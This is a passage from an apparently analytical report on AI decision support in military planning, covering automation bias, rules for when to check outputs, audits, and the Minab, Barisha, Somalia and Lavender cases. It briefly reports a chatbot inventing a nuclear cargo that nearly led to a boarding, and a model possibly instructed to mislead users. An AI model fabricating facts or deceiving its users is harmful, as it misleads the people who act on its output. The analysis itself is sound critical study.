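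*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations affected people who could not verify a model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them accept more answers, right or wrong. Only dual explanations, which give the case for and against an answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A planning staff could do the same fairly easily by also asking the model for the case against its recommendation.

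Feedback also helps people match their trust to a system's reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), LLMs persuaded people to accept false answers to scientific reasoning questions. People who learned the correct answers afterwards adjusted their trust to the model's record, though far from perfectly. Some recognised that a model was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. An officer would need to know which, because an error-prone model calls for more checking, while a compromised one should be switched off. Planners also get much less feedback than these participants did, and it may come weeks later.

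### Training and qualification

Probasco and colleagues think operators should begin with study and safe experiments, then gain experience before they qualify. Kahn argues that armed forces could do this better than companies because they have more control over their people's training and procedures.

The evidence that training helps is moderately good. In one study in Romeo and Conti's review, people who knew that a system might make errors checked its output more thoroughly. In another, training in wound care made people less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, although training may not have been the reason. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter at least as much as knowledge of AI, so a supply officer may be better at checking a supply plan than an AI specialist.

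But experience does not protect against every error. When 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI help, the inexperienced ones were more likely to act on wrong advice, but errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Training may therefore help analysts catch Maven's false detections but do little to help them notice vehicles it misses. A short course might even increase reliance, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate AI background switched to the AI's advice most often. Qualifications also go out of date when a supplier changes the model, which is a good reason for the repeated certification CSET recommends.

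### An independent first judgement

Seeing the machine's answer first may shape what an officer notices. The officer can instead record a judgement before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict version of this, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

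The researchers used ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. They paired people's unaided answers with the AI's to calculate how the method would have performed. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

The gain came mainly because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI correctly disagreed with someone's first answer, that person adopted its advice only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. This independence was a disadvantage when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 percent of cases, while people who had first answered correctly kept their answer 80 percent of the time after seeing the bad advice.

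The method was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. If those gaps stayed the same, the method would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53 percent. Unlike a doctor's patients, an enemy might try to fool the software, and decoys at the place that matters most might well push its accuracy that low. The decoys might also fool the first analyst, in which case the analyst and the AI would agree and nobody would look again.

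The method also takes staff time, since it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It works only for questions with a few fixed answers. Two complete plans will never match exactly, so a staff would have to apply it to specific questions within a plan, such as whether a bridge can carry tanks. For the plan as a whole, the MDMP already has a looser version, in which the commander analyses the mission separately from the staff. A commander could do the same with software by ranking the courses of action before seeing the software's ranking.

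In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose slowing people down after they have seen the advice, using "reflection machines", which prompt them to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which give reasons to doubt the advice. An experiment in Romeo and Conti's review found that forcing people to think in this way reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked it less than simple explanations, so a busy staff may look for ways around it.

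### When to check

No staff can check everything, so it needs a rule for deciding what to check. It should check an output when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm that checking would avert, is greater than the cost of the delay:

p × A > C

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, A is the average harm a check would prevent when the output is wrong, and C is the harm the delay causes. A and C must be in the same unit, such as minutes.

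Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of errors. A wrong travel time would delay a brigade by two hours. A wrong target would be far worse, and the commander would accept 5,000 minutes of delay, or about three and a half days, to avoid one.

| | Travel time | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Harm if nobody catches the error | 120 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
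| Harm a check averts | 0.8 × 120 = 96 minutes | 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 minutes |
| Check if the error rate is above | 5 ÷ 96 = 5.2% | 5 ÷ 4,000 = 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
| Checks without an error needed to show that the rate is lower | 71 | About 3,000 |

(The last row assumes 95 percent confidence and allows for the errors that a check misses.) If the model gets one travel time in ten wrong, a check averts 9.6 minutes of harm on average and is worth the five minutes it takes. If the model gets one in 50 wrong, a check averts less than two minutes of harm, and the officer should skip it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a fuller model that includes the time spent redoing the work after finding an error. If recalculating a travel time takes ten minutes, the error rate above which a check is worthwhile rises from 5.2 to 5.7 percent.

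The rule fails when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose a staff has checked 100 outputs of each kind and found no errors. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7 percent. That is below the threshold for travel times, so the staff can stop checking each one. For targets, a rate of 3.7 percent would make each check worth 148 minutes, while a rate of 0.05 percent would make it worth only two. Both rates are consistent with finding no errors in 100 outputs, so the staff can't use the rule to decide whether to check targets. It is safer to keep checking them unless the delay itself would lead to deaths.

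More experience doesn't always solve this. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that a government that attacks first based on an AI's reading of enemy troop movements can hardly ever find out whether the reading was wrong, because the attack changes what the enemy does next. In such cases, the staff can't estimate p from past decisions, however many there are.

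People also follow a version of the rule without doing the arithmetic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book about AI that writes software, observes that even for a reviewer who means to be careful, skimming becomes rational when the harm from a missed error feels remote. It recommends making checks quicker. If better links to the evidence cut the target check from five minutes to one, the check would be worth doing even at an error rate of 1 in 4,000.

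### Audits and incident records

A staff that checks only the outputs the rule selects will learn nothing about errors in the rest. An audit fills this gap by fully checking a random sample of all outputs, including those that looked safe. The auditors can also plant known errors and count how many the staff finds, to estimate the share of errors the staff catches, which the example above assumed to be 80 percent.

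Auditors also miss errors. In experiments reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reading long logs of an AI agent's actions overlooked small mistakes with large consequences. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so checking a very accurate system may require more resources than checking a mediocre one. It also shows that higher volume can outweigh better accuracy. If a reviewing office receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

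Using a second AI to audit the first makes checking easier, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that the two may have the same weaknesses. If each misses one error in ten and their failures are independent, only one error in 100 gets past both. If they fail on the same cases, one in ten still gets past both, and the audit report falsely reassures the unit.

Incident records let other units learn from an error. Probasco and colleagues propose that the Responsible AI officer write the reports, and that some be published to help other armed forces and reassure the public. A public record might also help a rival government recognise a malfunction that could otherwise look like an attack. But an enemy can learn from the reports what fools the system, so armed forces will want to keep many of them secret.

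Records of a system's errors contain only those that somebody noticed and was willing to report. They also need a count of total use, since 12 errors are alarming in 200 outputs but may not be in 200,000. Holding individuals responsible is no substitute for keeping these records. A study in Romeo and Conti's review found that accountability measures had no significant effect on automation bias.

### Deadlines, skills and vendors

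An organisation can undo these remedies without meaning to. Suppose two analysts must clear 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. They can check only 24, so they must accept or reject the other 36 on the machine's recommendation alone. If their superiors expect most of the list to be approved, the deadline has much the same effect as an order to trust the software. The Army applied the same pressure more directly when it trained Patriot crews to trust their system.

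Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that capable systems will lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that good judgement still needs. Officers may also stop cross-checking because they believe the system has already done it. The same paper argues for more AI in planning, including software that would cut one stage of the air-tasking cycle from 12–18 hours to a few, with time for people to review the result. Under pressure, however, a headquarters could easily cut the review as well.

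Officers' ability to check a system's output can decline over time. Junior officers learn what a sound supply plan looks like partly by writing bad ones and having a superior correct them. If software writes the drafts, fewer officers will get that practice, and in ten years fewer senior officers may be able to spot an error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this loss for work in general. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies linking heavy use of AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking, although people who dislike such thinking may use the tools more. Army trainers were also complaining about weak planning skills long before LLMs. Regular exercises without the software would preserve some skill and show how much the unit had lost.

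Dependence on a vendor makes the error rate harder to know. Probasco and colleagues note that commanders may lack access to the details of how a system works, or may not understand them. The vendor can also change the system before a unit has finished testing it. A unit that checks 50 targets a day would need 60 days to collect the 3,000 clean checks in the example, so if the vendor updates the model every month, the unit would never complete that many checks on one version. The Pentagon made a much bigger change when it replaced Claude in Maven, and any error rates that staffs had measured for Claude would be of little use in judging its successors. Contracts could require notice of each update and time to repeat the tests.

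Müller and colleagues call for more attention to "integrators", the people who fit a system into an organisation and explain developers and users to each other. After a failure, people tend to blame either the design or the user, and may overlook that nobody told the developers how the staff actually worked. A vendor's own engineers can act as integrators, but then the unit depends on the vendor to say when its product is unsuitable.

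### Is calibrated trust the wrong goal?

Benk and Sokol object to using calibrated trust as the general goal of AI-assisted decision-making. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but perhaps should have waited, turned back or looked for trees.

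A headquarters can trust a machine's ranking of three attack plans exactly as much as it deserves and still go wrong, because it should have delayed the attack instead. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and setting the goals and alternatives. Calibrating trust helps people decide whether to let the machine choose an option. But it takes the goals as given, and working with an AI may change what its users want and therefore the standard for judging its advice.

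One reply is to define reliance more rigorously, using statistical decision theory and a stated value for each outcome. Benk and Sokol argue that this works only once somebody has defined the decision problem. The checking rule above has the same limitation, because a commander first had to decide that avoiding a wrong target was worth 5,000 minutes.

Another reply is that the critique should address reliance instead of trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) identifies appropriate reliance, not trust, as the main objective in research on people and automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. This is a better goal than a feeling of trust, and it can be measured by what people do, but it still assumes that the advice is either correct or incorrect.

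Measuring trust directly also has practical problems. *CRiDiT* (2026) reports on a system designed to estimate a user's trust and the software's trustworthiness and close the gap between them. The two estimates were based on such different kinds of evidence that a gap might come only from how they were measured. The system also had no effective way to reduce excessive trust.

The critique is right about the choice of objectives but much less persuasive about bridges, fuel and vehicle detections, because a staff can count errors there and adjust. For the parts of a plan that nobody can score, a staff can still compare drafts that put different priorities first, as Denzel's planners did. A commander who writes down a preferred plan before reading the model's can also see exactly where the model changed it.

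## What has happened when recommendations were acted on in war?

The checks that Probasco and colleagues recommend help only if someone carries them out before a strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American military records still listed the building as a naval facility. Officials told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had recommended the building as a target for that day. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources.

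### From naval base to school

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 it seems to have been walled off from the base, with separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, takes these details from Bloomberg's investigation of 18 September 2026, whose sources took part in the unreleased Pentagon review.

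One American analyst did notice the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the database from which the military develops targets. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in it in 2020, and the planned replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

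Many accounts also list old imagery as a cause. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the pictures behind the strike were seven years old. But a picture from 2019 should already have shown the walls and the separate entrances. If that figure is right, either someone mistook the school for a naval building or nobody looked closely. Boyd's idea of orientation fits this well, because the database label would have shaped what analysts expected to see.

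The building did not move, so planners would have treated it as a deliberate target, one chosen well in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual checks. US Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes.

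Doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab site or whether anyone asked for the image comparison.

Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, when it had once taken hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons had hit the site, which rules out a stray missile.

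A short check might have been enough. At five minutes per target, one person could have compared 1,000 targets with a current public map in about 83 hours, and a team of ten could have done it in a little over eight. Central Command used to have a team of ten working to reduce civilian harm, but only one person was left by the time of the war.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reported the cut at Central Command. According to Torpey, such teams across the Pentagon had lost roughly 90 percent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people in total. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

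The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon keeps the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as Minab.

The Pentagon said it was reassessing its approach and had moved these functions into the combatant commands, according to *Pentagon concedes it's reworking how it wants to handle efforts*, a summary of Associated Press reporting. This is hard to reconcile with the staffing at Central Command, a combatant command whose own team had shrunk to one person. By August the Pentagon was moving towards restoring up to half of the roles that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which cites The Atlantic.

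A full team might still have missed the school. But the team's job was to ask who else might be in a building, and it was reduced before a campaign with an unusually long list of buildings to strike.

### How many people died

The United States has published no death toll. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 boys and girls, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian harm, reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156, including 120 children.

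Several other counts are higher. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, and Femena's *The children of Minab Report* (2026) both give 168 deaths. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. Iranian media initially reported 175 to 180, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 Minab school attack*.

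### People, data or Maven?

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have found the school.

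That may be true of software designed to make such a search. But Palantir did not add a function for re-examining the intelligence behind a target until after the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, so the potential of such software doesn't excuse the system Central Command was using.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September did not dispute that the data was stale, but they also cited the staff cuts, the pace and an overreliance on Maven. Some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it's unclear why they thought it would. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

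These accounts are mostly consistent. The problem began with a bad record that Maven did not create. If Bloomberg's sources are right, users then made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Central Command also seems not to have told users which checks Maven did not perform, which is a failure of what Probasco and colleagues call scope.

Several of the people giving these accounts have an interest in the answer. Officers who approved the target may prefer to blame the software, while Palantir has a product to defend and employs several former senior officers. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which EconoTimes notes was his own assessment. He is very probably correct, and Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human decision,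 but his assessment doesn't establish what that person had seen or checked.

### What remains unknown about Maven's part

Radio Zamaneh points out that nobody has explained why the old data stayed on the target list. There are several further gaps in the account of Maven:

- What "recommended" means. Maven may have judged the site important, matched it with available missiles, or simply returned an entry that planners had put in.
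- Whether a language model handled the record. Claude was part of Maven at the time, and Albergotti describes its work as scanning and summarising documents. No published evidence shows that it processed the Minab file.
- What the reviewers saw on their screens, and how long they spent on it.
- How many other targets had outdated records. Palantir's new function has reportedly caught some anomalies already, which suggests that Minab was not the only one.
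- Whether US forces would have hit the school without Maven.

The last question matters most for judging the software. A staff with older tools would have had the same wrong label and might have struck the building anyway, on the same day or later in the week. It might also have worked through fewer targets and had time to notice the playground. No public evidence shows that noticing it was the more likely outcome, which an investigator would have to establish to say that Maven caused the deaths. The case that Maven made the error harder to catch is stronger, though it still depends on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

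### Inquiries and official responses

According to Bloomberg's sources, some people in the Pentagon had learned by the end of that day, only hours after the strike, that American missiles were responsible. An official gave the Associated Press a similar account, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March, however, President Trump said he thought Iran had done it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, the closest the military has come to an admission.

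In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Bloomberg's sources said in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months. In October, officials reportedly planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

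The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

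These changes address the failure directly, and a search of public maps would probably have found this school. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a bad record and nobody corrects it, the record can later mislead a planner who uses another system.

The new checks could also lead reviewers to do less checking themselves. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of every 100 outdated records and the software catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 92. If the reviewers stop looking because Maven now does it, the total falls to 80. That is still more than the reviewers caught alone, but if the software caught only 50, the headquarters would catch fewer outdated records than before. Users who once wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated records now have some reason to believe it, so Central Command needs to tell them how often Maven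 misses one.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The strike on Minab supports their view if Petraeus is right that a person approved it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on who decides. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them.

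### The wider campaign in Iran

Most of the targets US forces struck in Iran were not schools, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. The wider result was still disappointing for the US government. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz.

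Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. That seems a fair criticism of how they used Maven, which can help a staff strike more targets but doesn't establish whether hitting them will end the war. AI did not create the problem, however. O'Connor recalls an American general in Korea and a defense secretary during the war in Afghanistan making similar remarks about running out of targets. Faster targeting may simply have brought Central Command to that point sooner.

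### Maven's first years in Syria and Somalia

Maven had influenced strikes long before the war in Iran. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The blast killed two farm labourers and tore off the right arm of their friend Barakat, whom they were driving home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the attack, relying on Katrina Manson's book for Maven's role.

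The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that the people in the vehicle were a threat. The US military rejected the claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, focuses mainly on Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, and the study finds that civilian harm from US operations rose after its introduction. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

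This before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that Maven caused the rise, because the rules for air strikes were also loosened at about the same time. The War Horse reports that in 2016 the Obama administration allowed strikes to protect American and African troops, so the military no longer had to show that a target posed an immediate threat to an American. President Trump loosened the rules further in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a Somali security official complained that there was too little intelligence to justify the strikes.

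Suppose a force makes 20 strikes in one year and 60 in the next, and one strike in ten kills a civilian in both years. The number of strikes that kill civilians rises from two to six, although each strike is no more likely to kill one. If the force introduced new software between the two years, comparing these totals would make the software look harmful.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because the number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified. Advocates claim that Maven made strikes safer, and harm may have risen less than it would have without it, but they would need the same missing data to show this.

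Counts of civilian deaths also differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars combines official statements with news reports, photographs, social media posts and military documents (The Intercept, 2020).

Part of the gap comes from how the military assesses allegations. US Africa Command judged claims about a strike on 2 August 2018 "non-credible", although Amnesty International interviewed seven people about it, including witnesses and people who saw the bodies (The Intercept (2019)). A study using only confirmed deaths would have almost nothing to compare, and one using local reports would depend on how well journalists and residents could reach each strike site.

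The military sometimes denies that AI played any part in a strike. On 2 February 2024, an American strike killed a civilian named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, and a Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point. Without the targeting records, outsiders cannot confirm this denial or establish that Maven contributed to a particular death in Somalia.

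### Gaza

The most detailed allegations about AI recommendations concern Israel's Lavender system. Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved wide use of its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent to be correct.

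If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, some 3,700 people on it were not militants. How the checkers decided that a name was correct matters more than the size of their sample, since a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Some officers said that Lavender marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A checker with a loose definition of a militant would have passed some of these people as correct.

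One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. The check could reveal that the system had marked a woman, but not that a man it had marked had a militant's old phone, so an officer could have reviewed every name and still removed very few of the errors.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that Lavender, which it calls a database, is not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

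Later reporting fits neither account completely. In December 2024 Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a percentage score, which contradicts the army's description. But her sources also described a rule requiring people to corroborate its predictions. Before the war analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence, and the army reduced this to one when the war began. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration.

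If Dwoskin's sources are right, the army had not set a 20-second glance as its standard, although some soldiers did even less. Practice may have varied between units and from week to week, so several of the officers could be telling the truth about what they saw. The army has not published records showing how many of the people it killed came from Lavender's list, or how many of those were civilians.

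A strike can kill many civilians even when the target is correctly identified. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli officers had used an AI-assisted audio tool to estimate where Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, was calling from. On 31 October 2023, air strikes killed Biari and, by Airwars' count, more than 125 civilians. The tool helped to find the right man but gave only an approximate location. The number of deaths also depended on how much civilian harm the Israeli commander would accept, and more accurate identification would not have changed that.

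### What the cases share and where they differ

In September 2026 Torpey described another American incident, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The error began at a different point than in the other cases.

| Case | What the software supplied | Where the error lay | What people did |
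|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | A recommendation to strike a listed site | A record years out of date | Apparently approved it without a current check |
| Barisha, 2019 | Detection of a vehicle | The judgement that its occupants were a threat, if Barakat is right | Called in an attack |
| Gaza, Lavender | Reportedly, a score for each person | Reportedly, about one marked name in ten | Accounts range from corroboration to 20 seconds or no check |
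| Chinese-flagged ship, 2026 | A chatbot's report on the cargo | A fact the model made up | Nearly boarded the ship |

These errors need different remedies. Updating the database would have taken the school in Minab off the list, but it would not have helped with Lavender, whose reported errors came from predictions about people. A better detector would not have helped in Barisha, because it would also have found the vehicle. The analyst who used the chatbot needed to ask for the source of the claim, a check that staffs already know how to make.

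As far as has been reported, people acted or prepared to act on the output in each case, so all of these systems formally remained decision support. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, argues that the line between assisting people and delegating to machines has blurred as Maven's role has grown. If the officers are right, Lavender supports this argument most clearly, because a reviewer who confirms only that a target is male leaves the rest of the identification to the software. Barisha supports it least, because the commander had to decide what the vehicle meant.

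These cases are a poor guide to how often such errors happen. Journalists investigate strikes that kill children and farm workers, but have little chance of learning about a strike that staff cancelled because Maven showed a family in the courtyard. Only the armed forces have the records needed to calculate an error rate.

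## Which planning judgements are machines poorly placed to make?

At Barisha, Maven detected a real vehicle, and the ground commander had to decide whether the people in it were a threat. Many writers think software will remain bad at such decisions because they require values, human choices are unpredictable, enemies deceive and war is disorderly. These arguments concern ability, so better AI could weaken them; legal and moral limits on delegation are a separate matter. The arguments do show that some planning questions have no answer anyone can check beforehand, but they give much weaker support to the claim that people answer those questions better than machines do.

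### Prediction and judgement

The best-known argument comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, who had sketched it in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Johnson's case for human commanders draws a similar line. In outline:

1. A decision combines data, prediction, judgement and action. Judgement here means deciding how good or bad each result would be.
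2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper but does not supply judgement.
3. A machine can replace a person only if it has plenty of good data and somebody can specify the judgement in advance.
4. War rarely meets both conditions.
5. Cheaper prediction therefore makes human judgement more valuable in war, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

Medicine illustrates the third premise. Some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, so a hospital could let software act on them. The right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient, and a doctor has to decide each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks the same way:

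| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Judgement hard to define | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The second premise is right about where values come from. When two officers weighted speed and safety differently, they preferred different plans for reaching the same town, and more data about the roads would not have settled the disagreement. But a machine may still be able to work out what its commander values. An LLM could ask the commander twenty questions, such as whether to accept a day's delay to save ten trucks, and fit weights to the answers. Those weights might well be better than a staff officer's guess that a criterion deserves a 6 rather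 than a 5. However, this method would not work if the commander has no settled view.

The fourth premise covers both a lack of past examples to learn from and a lack of facts about the present. The lack of examples matters less than it did in 2020 because language models can reason about an unfamiliar problem from a description. But if nobody has seen the enemy's reserve, a better model can only suggest where it might be.

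The commander can't observe it either. Poor data and hard judgements make strategy difficult for machines, but people have the advantage only if they do better under the same conditions, and the essay doesn't directly compare them with machines. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that a large literature in political psychology describes how badly people judge under pressure. The claim that somebody has to supply the values therefore seems much better supported than the claim that people are better strategists.

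### Physical events and human choices

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sets out an earlier version of CSET's framework for commanders. The title alludes to Croesus, the ancient king who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire, and he attacked and destroyed his own.

The paper argues that forecasters do well when they understand the laws behind an event and have observed many like it. Missile trajectories and weather meet both conditions, although even weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions meet neither, because nobody has found laws for them, observers can infer opinions only from words and actions, and data about one population may be misleading when applied to another. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, as in a game of rock, paper,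 scissors. The paper concludes that "humans must still exercise judgement" in battlefield decisions.

AI can't eliminate uncertainty from military planning, although Probasco and colleagues find that hope in a Russian statement on military AI. Someone who has tossed a fair coin 10,000 times knows the odds very well but still can't predict the next toss, and neither can a computer. Uncertainty that nobody can reduce is a reason to plan for several outcomes, but not a reason to prefer a human forecaster.

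Most enemy decisions also depend partly on physical constraints. Suppose an enemy commander could cross a river at any of five places. Only three have bridges that can carry tanks, and fuel can reach only two of those by dawn. Software that handles loads, roads and fuel well can reduce the five possibilities to two, which may be most of the help a staff needs. It would have much less basis for predicting which of the two the commander will choose.

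How a system words a forecast can make the forecast's limits clearer. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording gives an officer reason to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine cases out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to almost 100. For uprisings, there may be few such cases, and even fewer from countries similar to the one in question.

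### An enemy who anticipates the forecast

An enemy who is trying to defeat the forecast creates a problem that the weather does not. The argument from deception has three steps:

1. A model bases its forecasts on how the enemy has behaved.
2. An enemy who can guess the forecast gains by doing something else.
3. The model will therefore tend to fail when the enemy most wants it to.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary facing good AI to "change the problem". The adversary could invent tactics that are hard to detect, pursue unexpected aims, corrupt the data, or present targets that are morally difficult to attack.

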